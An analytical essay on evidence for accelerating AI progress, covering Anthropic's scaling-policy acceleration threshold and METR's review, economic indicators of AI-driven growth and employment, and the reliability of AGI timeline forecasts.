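
Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safety measures the company will take as its models improve. The version that took effect in July 2026 defines a dramatic acceleration by two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in computation or other inputs.

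Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research by a large amount, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

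In early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its initial public offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it has already met it. Cotra's view is reasonable because the policy covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it has observed, and requires only that AI be a plausible cause.

The published numbers are inconclusive, though. METR's main estimate is slightly below two, and its interval extends well to either side. METR also compared the recent pace with an average over 19 months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The ratio is lower if progress was faster than that average for a sustained part of those months, and higher if AI was already helping in 2025, because the pace without AI would have been slower. If the policy required AI alone to double the pace, an effect of 1.7 would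 not be enough.

Cotra also claims that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. A tenfold gain in labour helps to produce better models, which would raise the gain further and bring the next models sooner. On this view, today's doubled pace would be an early part of a steep curve.

A single measurement of faster AI research can't show whether the pace is still rising, because it would fit either continued acceleration or a one-time increase to a new, constant pace.

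Davidson examines the three links and sees only a moderate case for compounding. METR's result suggests that better models supply much more research labour than he had expected. It is also some evidence that research effort produces better models more easily than he had thought. It is weaker evidence on whether extra labour can keep raising total effort. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the view that labour is nearly useless without more computing power. This doesn't test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.

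Some improvements to training methods may also work only at a larger scale, so researchers would need larger training runs to find them. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the outcome of the feedback is still uncertain.

Money could be another limit. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous author reads an OpenAI chart as showing that researchers near the top of its range for AI use were using $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, about double the figure five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay thinks it can double only a few more times before becoming unaffordable. To the extent that companies get more AI labour by spending more rather than by building better models, the gains will stop when spending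 stops growing.

### Explanations that don't involve AI researchers

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that another pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers a different explanation. The speed-up on Epoch's public index in 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models that year. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, when it did so by a similar factor of about two. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were still weak in 2024. Anthropic's may therefore be the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

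This is a serious objection, because each company has sped up only once. If AI help were now doubling the pace of research, one would expect OpenAI to be speeding up a second time, since its researchers also use agents heavily. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with some general acceleration but not with a doubling. However, METR agrees that non-AI factors mattered in late 2025. It claims that AI is the main reason progress is still fast a year later, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that claim. The late arrival of a training method could explain why the pace rose, but METR's team saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not.

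The shape of the chart is also open to dispute. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models rule that out, in his view, and adding the latest ones raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9. (This 1.7 is an earlier estimate of the overall pace and has nothing to do with the 1.7-fold effect of AI.)

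But a jump could account for part of the rise. When dprkay redrew the chart with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper line, the fit was quite good, and the line was only 1.63 times as steep as before. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from Mythos raised the figure to 1.69. If AI caused 80% of the excess, a pace of 1.63 would put its effect at 1.5 instead of 1.7.

Hiring may have contributed too. dprkay notes that 2 of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted in METR's assessment brought it up. One ranked it first among the causes, and the other put it in the top two. A third preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted and that is described only as a non-AI factor.

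Given these objections, an AI effect between a factor of about 1.2 and 2 is easy to defend. Even the low end counts against an immediate plateau, because AI would be adding to research effort while better models continued to arrive. But an effect in this range hardly distinguishes a gradual transition from a sudden one. A doubled pace is a trend break, and whether it leads to a jump depends on how the pace changes afterward.

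### What later measurements would show

If METR repeated the assessment in November 2027 with the same index and baseline, the results might be read as follows. The cut-offs are judgments and assume that computing power and staff keep growing at their present rates.

| Outcome | Pace over the year to November 2027 | Pattern within the year |
|---|---|---|
| Compounding | 3.5 or more | Faster in the second half than in the first |
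| Steady speed | About 1.6 to 2.3 | Little change |
| Fading | Below 1.4 | Slower in the second half, even as AI does more of the research |

The cut-off for compounding has to be high because the measurement is imprecise. If the error is proportionally as large as in 2026, an estimate of 3.5 would have an interval of about 2.8 to 5.2, which starts roughly where the current interval ends. A result of 2.7 would suggest compounding without establishing it. Fading would be harder to detect. The interval around an estimate of 1.2 would extend up to about 1.8, so convincing evidence would require two or three such results in a row.

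A change in AI's own contribution would be an earlier clue. Lifland and colleagues ran one version of their forecasting model on the assumption that AI's effect was 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. If both figures were right, the increase due to AI would have more than tripled in six months, from 0.2 to 0.7, as would be expected at the start of compounding. But the difference is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. Regular measurements with one method would be more useful than a thorough assessment every few years.

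Comparing companies would help test nostalgebraist's explanation. If OpenAI's models started improving faster again without a new training method, and so did those of other companies with good internal agents, AI's help with research would be the obvious common cause. If Anthropic stayed at its new pace and no other company sped up, a late benefit from reinforcement learning would look more likely.

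Even a rising pace would not prove that *r* is above 1. While people still do part of the research, the pace can rise because AI takes over more of their tasks, and that source of growth ends once AI does all of the research. The simple model applies fully only after that point. Researchers inside a company could estimate *r* sooner by tracking the total research effort put into its software, including labour and experiments, and the computation needed to train a model to a fixed score. If the accumulated effort quadrupled and the computation needed fell to an eighth, two doublings of effort would have produced three doublings of efficiency, and *r* would be 1.5. If the computation needed only halved, *r* would be 0.5, and progress would slow once AI had no more human work to take over, unless the company kept adding computers.

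## Effects on output, work and wages

If AI takes over more and more of people's work, the change should eventually appear in statistics on output, employment and pay, which governments collect without the cooperation of AI companies. These statistics can also help test whether intermediate systems have visible effects before human-level ones arrive, a part of the claim of a gradual transition that capability tests don't cover.

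### Nordhaus's model of runaway growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the Yale economist William Nordhaus worked out which economic statistics should change first if computers were about to cause explosive growth. He dated the "singularity" from when growth passes 20% a year, but looked for signs that would appear well before then, and before output met Christiano's doubling criterion.

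The model has two inputs, labour and information capital, such as computers and software. Technology makes each unit of capital more productive every year. Output then grows by

*α* × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

where *α* is roughly the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital.

Whether *α* rises depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses switch between capital and labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, a 1% fall in the price of capital relative to wages makes businesses use 1.25% more capital per worker. Their spending on capital therefore rises relative to their spending on labour, and *α* climbs towards 1. With an elasticity below 1, spending on capital falls relative to spending on labour, *α* shrinks, and the supply of labour limits growth however good computers become.

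A rising *α* is powerful because the economy produces its own capital. Suppose that labour is constant, capital grows as fast as output and technology improves capital by 5% a year. Output then grows by 5% × *α* ÷ (1 − *α*):

| Capital's share of income | Yearly growth of output |
|---|---|
| 40% | 3.3% |
| 60% | 7.5% |
| 80% | 20% |
| 90% | 45% |

Nordhaus simulated a faster improvement of 10% a year with an elasticity of 1.25, and growth exploded after about 70 years. In year 80, wages were rising by 200% a year, even though workers by then received almost none of total income. In this model, the warning sign is a fall in labour's share of income while wages keep rising.

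Consumers could also speed up growth by spending more of their money on whatever is improving fastest. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American consumption back to 1929 and found that spending had shifted slightly toward the slower-improving ones, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

### The six tests and their update

Nordhaus proposed six tests and applied them to American data up to about 2015. Two were weakly positive, and extrapolating those two put the singularity roughly a century away. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* kept three of the tests, added other indicators and now updates its ratings every month. These are the ratings from July 2026:

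| Sign | Nordhaus's reading | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Ambiguous: close to 1 | Dropped, because consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Faster productivity growth | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s | Neutral |
| Rising capital share | Positive: would reach 80% around 2100 | Strong evidence |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Negative: the ratio was falling slowly | Dropped, because the ratio might fall in a real boom |
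| Rising share of information capital | Positive: more than a century away | Mild on two measures, strong on a third |
| Productivity gains that official figures miss | Negative | Dropped for now, for lack of regular data |

For the last test, Nordhaus reasoned that if computers were improving much faster than the statistics recorded, the industries that use them would show unexplained gains in productivity, but few of them did.

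The elasticity test may have limited value, because an elasticity near 1 today could change as AI learns more of the work. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy that reaches runaway growth even though capital and labour start out as poor substitutes. Machines accumulate data from production and get better at each task until they can replace people in all of them.

Of the lab's 12 indicators, six were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. The lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". For each indicator, it fits a trend to the data up to 2019, takes the 2010 level and simulates how far the indicator might have moved from that level by chance. "Strong" means only that the current value is above 95% of the simulations, and "mild" means that it is above between 80% and 95% of them.

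Chance alone would therefore put two or three of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong groups. An indicator that had been rising steadily since the 1990s could also be rated "strong" just by continuing to rise. Both of the strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, follow this pattern. They fit the model, but neither shows a change that began with modern AI.

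One of the added indicators comes closer to identifying an economy that no longer needs workers. It measures how much of each dollar spent on electronics ends up paying for capital, across the whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without any labour. In July the figure was flat or falling slightly.

### What the latest official figures show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives these figures for American businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026:

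| Measure | Latest quarter, as a yearly rate | Change over the past year | Is AI a demonstrated cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | +4.9% | +2.6% | Partly, through spending on data centres |
| Output per hour | +4.9% | +2.4% | No |
| Hours worked | Unchanged | +0.2% | No |
| Hourly pay after inflation | +1.0% | +0.7% | No |

Labour's share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Here too nobody has shown that AI is the cause.

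One quarter's productivity growth is a poor guide to the trend. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, productivity grew at a yearly rate of 1.4% in the second quarter and, by the first estimate, 3.6% in the third. Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but barely above the average of 2.2% since 1947.

AI has so far affected output most clearly through the construction of data centres. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for about 90% of American growth in the first half of 2025. This growth comes from spending on AI rather than from work that AI does, so it would look the same if the investors turned out to be wrong and AI reached a plateau next year.

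Whether AI has begun to raise productivity is disputed. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, said that a "liftoff" had begun after productivity growth doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). His theory is that a new technology's effect on productivity follows a J-shaped curve. Companies first spend time and money on reorganising, which holds measured productivity down, and the gains come later.

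The Nightly cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that found almost no underlying productivity gain after excluding the effect of the investment boom. Tighter immigration policy may also have raised average productivity by removing workers from less productive industries. If nine workers produce $60 an hour each and a tenth produces $20, the average is $56. When the tenth leaves, the average rises by 7% to $60, though nobody has become more productive. Brynjolfsson could still be right, but the lab's tracker showed no break in productivity growth in July.

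The record low in labour's share is also hard to attribute to AI. The share began falling long before language models existed. Haver Analytics points out that the official measure counts customs duties as part of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. If workers get $53 of every $100 of output and new duties add $1 to the total, their measured share drops from 53% to 52.5% with no change in how businesses divide their income. After removing such taxes, Haver Analytics found no sign that AI had pushed the share down by early 2026.

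### Jobs in exposed occupations

National totals could hide large changes in the few occupations where people use AI most. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) looked for such changes in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

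The 19% gap is measured relative to employment in less exposed occupations, so it is not the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. If both groups started at 100 and the less exposed group grew to 105, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at 85, a fall of 15%. If the exposed group made up 2% of all workers, the gap would equal only about 0.4% of total employment, which is easy to miss in national figures.

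The gap has been widening. It was 13% in the first version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, from August 2025, and 16% that November. Those estimates controlled for shocks to individual companies, so a general hiring freeze at firms that employ many programmers would not explain them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does tasks in place of people, and that the results held when they excluded technology companies.

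However, the pattern weakens after controlling for education, parts of it began before generative AI, and it is stronger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive indicators and do not claim to estimate the effect of AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such damage in the US government's monthly household survey. Between earlier summers and June, July and August 2026, unemployment did not rise by a statistically significant amount more among recent graduates than among older graduates or young people without a degree. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

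Both results can be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the exposed occupation but isn't unemployed. A household survey also includes far fewer recent graduates than a payroll company's records, so it can miss a moderate effect.

French data show a similar pattern in hiring. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since the end of 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI. But fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. Employers may be adjusting by recruiting fewer beginners and keeping the staff they have.

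*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in highly exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure by how people in 321 occupations actually used Anthropic's Claude. The payroll study found nearly the reverse, with employers adjusting mainly through jobs and much less through pay.

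The fall was largest among service workers, at 24.3%, and top earners saw none, whereas I would expect AI to affect programmers and analysts before waiters.

Low earners had received unusually large pay rises just after the pandemic, and the end of those rises could produce the same pattern without AI.

Together, the studies make an early effect on young workers plausible but not proven. A gradual transition would produce something like it, with employers handing beginners' tasks to AI before those of experienced people. But a plateau in AI capabilities would also produce much the same effect for a few years, because companies would still be learning to use the models they already have.

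### The test from interest rates

Interest rates could respond before output does, because they depend on what people expect. Somebody who expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer more interest to attract savings. A common formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their incomes, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. If *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Rates would also rise if capital became more productive, since businesses would pay more to borrow.

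Investors may think a boom is possible without being sure of it. Suppose the boom would bring five years of growth at 2% and then five at 20%, while the alternative is 2% throughout. With the same *ρ* and *θ*, the ten-year real rate would be:

| Probability investors give the boom | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.6% |
| 25% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 6.5% |
| 100% | 12.0% |

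A small chance of a boom changes the interest rate only slightly. A boom would make people rich, and an extra dollar would then be worth little to them, so they value a bond mainly for what it pays if no boom comes.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab applies the test to ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. In July 2026 it rated their yields as mild evidence, elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". It had rated them neutral in an earlier version, so the yields are close to the boundary between the two ratings. Government borrowing and the cost of building data centres could raise yields by that much even if no one expected explosive growth.

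Some expectations about AI would lower interest rates, because people who fear that AI will take their jobs have a reason to save more. People who expect it to kill them have a reason to save less, which raises rates, so a high rate would not necessarily be good news. The test can also only detect a boom that investors foresee, since a sudden transition that surprised them would leave rates unchanged until it happened.

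### Why the signs may come late

AI may spread through the economy as slowly as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" technologies even though both transformed society.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) restated the position in November. Kapoor and his colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and its eventual effects to be transformative, but think people and organisations will change more slowly than the models. They don't treat bottlenecks such as slow clinical trials as permanent, and want researchers to ask how to speed up such trials.

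They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Another reason for the weak economic effects may be that the models still can't do much of the work, as the trials on real jobs also suggest.

Demand could be a further limit. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) asks whether people will buy enough extra computation as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and use rises by only half, total spending falls by a quarter. AI might then transform programming and mathematics but have little effect on most other activities. Quiggin finds this outcome slightly more plausible at present than one in which AI takes over the economy, but says nobody can tell for sure.

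Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks that AGI will blend smoothly into existing growth and that people looking back will be unable to find the point where the growth curve bent, according to Wu's paraphrase. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports that the economist Michael Spence likewise thinks the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in statistics.

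Growth of about 2% a year already includes the effects of computers and the internet, and AI might only keep growth at that rate by replacing older sources of growth as they fade. But this is much harder to accept for AI that can do most human work. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, predicted in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can, but would not greatly speed up productivity growth. Nordhaus thinks the first prediction probably contradicts the second.

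### Whether the claim is still testable

If the tasks left to people are a bottleneck, output can understate how much work AI has taken over. For a rough calculation, suppose that the economy needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, that AI takes over some of them at no cost, and that the people who did them move to the rest. If AI takes over half the work, twice as many people can do the other half, so output doubles and then stops growing.

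| Share of work AI takes over | Largest possible rise in output | Extra growth per year if it takes 10 years | If it takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1-fold | 1.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 50% | 2-fold | 7.2 points | 1.7 points |
| 80% | 5-fold | 17.5 points | 4.1 points |

An extra 0.3 points of growth a year would be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, so Karpathy could easily be right about the early part of a transition, but an extra 7 points would be unmistakable. AI could take over half of all work without an obvious break in growth only if adoption lasted for decades, displaced workers found little useful to do, or other sources of growth collapsed at the same time.

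Output growth could be a misleading guide to progress in AI, even when AI's effect on output is large. Nordhaus gives the example of an aeroplane's crew. Going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none means the number of pilots no longer limits output. If many jobs need a person for one last task, steady progress in AI could produce modest gains for years and then a leap in output. Economic figures would then show something close to a sudden transition, though anyone testing the models would have expected it.

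Defenders of the slow-adoption view must therefore say how long adoption should take for the gradual claim to be testable. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, shows how specific they could be. In its modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

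Ordinary growth in 2030 would rule out the extreme scenario but would still be consistent with the modest scenario, a plateau or a jump in 2031, which are almost impossible to tell apart using current figures. Narrower comparisons are more promising for the next few years. If employers are gradually handing work to AI, the gap in young people's employment should spread to older workers and more occupations as models improve, and firms that adopt AI early should pull ahead of similar firms that don't. If the gap stayed confined to beginners' jobs while capability kept rising, bottlenecks would be the main limit on how much work AI takes over.

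Economic evidence could also refute the claim of a gradual transition, but only slowly. Suppose trials showed that AI could do most computer-based jobs for less than a person's wage, and 20 years later employment in those jobs and growth in output per hour had barely changed. Human-level AI would then have arrived without the visible effects that the claim requires.

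## Forecasts as evidence of near-term arrival

Few people can wait 20 years to see whether the economy responds to AI, and those who have to decide sooner often rely on forecasts of when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. Most forecasters now give earlier dates than they did a few years ago, but this shift may not add to the evidence from capability trends and trials on real jobs.

But a forecast is partly a summary of that same evidence. If somebody extends METR's time-horizon trend and predicts that AI will finish month-long tasks by mid-2027, a person who already knows the trend learns nothing new. The likelihood ratio for a forecast should therefore take the known data as given:

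P(forecast | gradual, known data) ÷ P(forecast | plateau, known data)

The ratio is close to 1 if the forecaster would have given the same date under either hypothesis. It can be further from 1 if, for example, the forecaster has seen unreleased models or has a record of interpreting the same data better than other people.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. For the 50% chance, the median answer was 2040 but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean by decades, and no early answer could lower it as much.

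AI Impacts has run a larger survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. In 2023, the date for even odds of human-level machine intelligence was 2047, seven years later than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, despite a decade of rapid progress. The later survey's stricter definition probably explains much of the difference. Its date for the full automation of labour was decades later. Sarma and colleagues add that rephrasing a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

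Changes between surveys are more informative than the dates themselves. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions were the same as in 2022, so changes in wording can't explain why the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier in one year.

Analysts also influence a survey's result. Each researcher gives only a few pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgment. Analysts can also misread a question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presents a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. According to the comments on it, the institute corrected its report after mishandling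 a question about other people's judgments.

In the newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. That already looks far too late, because OpenAI announced a solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. This is a good reason not to treat 2047 as strong evidence against an earlier arrival, though it doesn't show that the dates for human-level intelligence are wrong by as much.

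Dates on forecasting platforms have moved further. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI in 2042 by an easier definition and in 2057 by a harder one. Sarma and colleagues report that platform forecasts with stated capability thresholds have shortened from 50 years to about five, counting from 2025, even where the thresholds include robotics. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that in November 2026 the forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

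### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027. In the group's November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues mainly forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher". An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. The milestone is narrower than human-level machine intelligence because it covers only one kind of work, but it sets a much higher standard for that work.

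They estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported productivity gains exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up from each extra point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
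| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of software improving itself | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the observed acceleration | February 2027 |

Research judgment here means skill at choosing which experiments are worth running. The straight-line method assumes that progress stays at its recent pace, with no further speed-up from AI. It gives July or September, depending on how it handles uncertainty about its inputs. The productivity and automation methods also leave out further speed-up, which would make their dates too late. But people may overstate how much AI helps them, which would make the productivity date too early.

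The capability index's earlier date assumes that AI had not significantly sped up research until a year ago. Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, but only if software can keep accelerating its own improvement without more hardware.

The last method uses the project's own model, which simulates many futures under different assumptions about AI research. Lifland and colleagues discard the simulations that don't match their estimate, based on METR's report, that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. The remaining simulations have a median date of February 2027. Also requiring the speedup to have been only 1.2-fold in May moves the date later, because that implies slower growth than in most of the other matching simulations.

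Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of at least a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Filtering the simulations is sound if the model is basically right and the measurement is accurate, but such an unlikely result should also raise doubts about both.

Suppose, for illustration, that METR had a 60% chance of reporting such a result if the true effect was at least 1.7-fold, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. Starting from the model's 4%, the probability that the effect really is that large becomes

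(0.04 × 0.60) ÷ (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 20%

The filtered forecast treats this probability as 100%. But the 4% may have been far too low. If a rival model had given the result a 40% chance, the result would shift the odds toward that model by a factor of at least 10. Lifland and colleagues accept that their model was wrong somewhere, but they could not establish where. The earliest date in the table therefore comes from the model that the new evidence counts against most.

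Taking everything into account, all the authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They say METR's report influenced their revision most.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

No forecasts of human-level intelligence have resolved yet, so the available track records concern nearer milestones. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. In that scenario, AI automates all programming at the start of 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of that pace, this would take 32 months, until late 2027.

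That is a fairly good result, because the scenario was not a central forecast. The forecasters considered 2027 the most likely single year but put their medians later, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case.

The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. A simple average of the 15 predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, so the group averaged by category instead. Results also varied widely between predictions. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%.

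According to Second Thoughts, AI's contribution to research was at 17% of the predicted level, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were saying that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The two measures are not identical, but such a large swing within a year suggests that nobody was measuring this effect well.

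In October, Benjamin Todd scored a wider range of forecasters in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

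| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

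Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were higher than most people's. His revenue forecast of $225 billion may turn out too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. Forecasters mainly underestimated what AI could do.

These misses are less damning than they look, because many have the same cause. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. Many of the guesses were too low because the faster trend continued, and many would have been too high if progress had slowed. The company leaders' better record is some evidence that they know useful things about unreleased models, but they could also be habitual optimists who got lucky.

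### What repeated revisions mean

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) presented a new model from the AI Futures Project that put full automation of programming three to five years later than the project's old model did. During 2026 the project's forecasts moved earlier again. The table gives two authors' median dates for an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The figures come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

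| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

A revision towards an earlier date is evidence that progress has beaten expectations. A long run of such revisions also suggests that the forecasts may be poorly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities don't match how often things happen. If someone gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030 but expects to say 70% next year, they should say 70% now. More generally, a forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so the upward and downward revisions they expect should cancel out. If most forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, they have probably been giving too little weight to fast progress.

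Past revisions don't imply that everyone should now subtract a few more years from their forecasts, because the direction of revision can change. Someone who had extrapolated the AI Futures Project's revisions at the end of 2025 would have moved the date later, just before new evidence favoured an earlier one. In 2025, Greenblatt likewise lowered the odds of very early automation, then revised towards faster progress in 2026 after several models beat expectations.

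A safer correction is to widen the range of dates. In August, Lifland's 10th-to-90th percentile range for the arrival of an automated coder was June 2027 to October 2070, while Kokotajlo's was January 2027 to April 2030. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two years since the start of 2026, so a range of little more than three years looks too narrow.

### One measurement, many forecasts

After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, many forecasters revised their dates within two weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among them, but also notes that there are many sceptics. Counting each revision as separate support for early arrival would overstate the evidence. If METR's report favours fast progress by 3 to 1, and five people revise their forecasts only because they read it, the combined evidence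 is still 3 to 1. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would give 3⁵, or 243 to 1.

When forecasters share only part of their evidence, their errors are partly correlated. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *c*, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent ones. Ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Even at 0.5 they are worth only 1.8.

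The methods in the November update overlap in the same way. Several rely on METR's estimate of the recent pace or on what AI company staff say about their own productivity, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it appears. In August, Lifland and colleagues made a better check by forecasting the arrival of an automated coder in three ways, using time horizons, programmers' productivity and AI revenue. The three forecasts gave similar dates. Revenue depends on customers' spending, so it doesn't share all the errors of a programming test, although the forecasts still used much of the same model.

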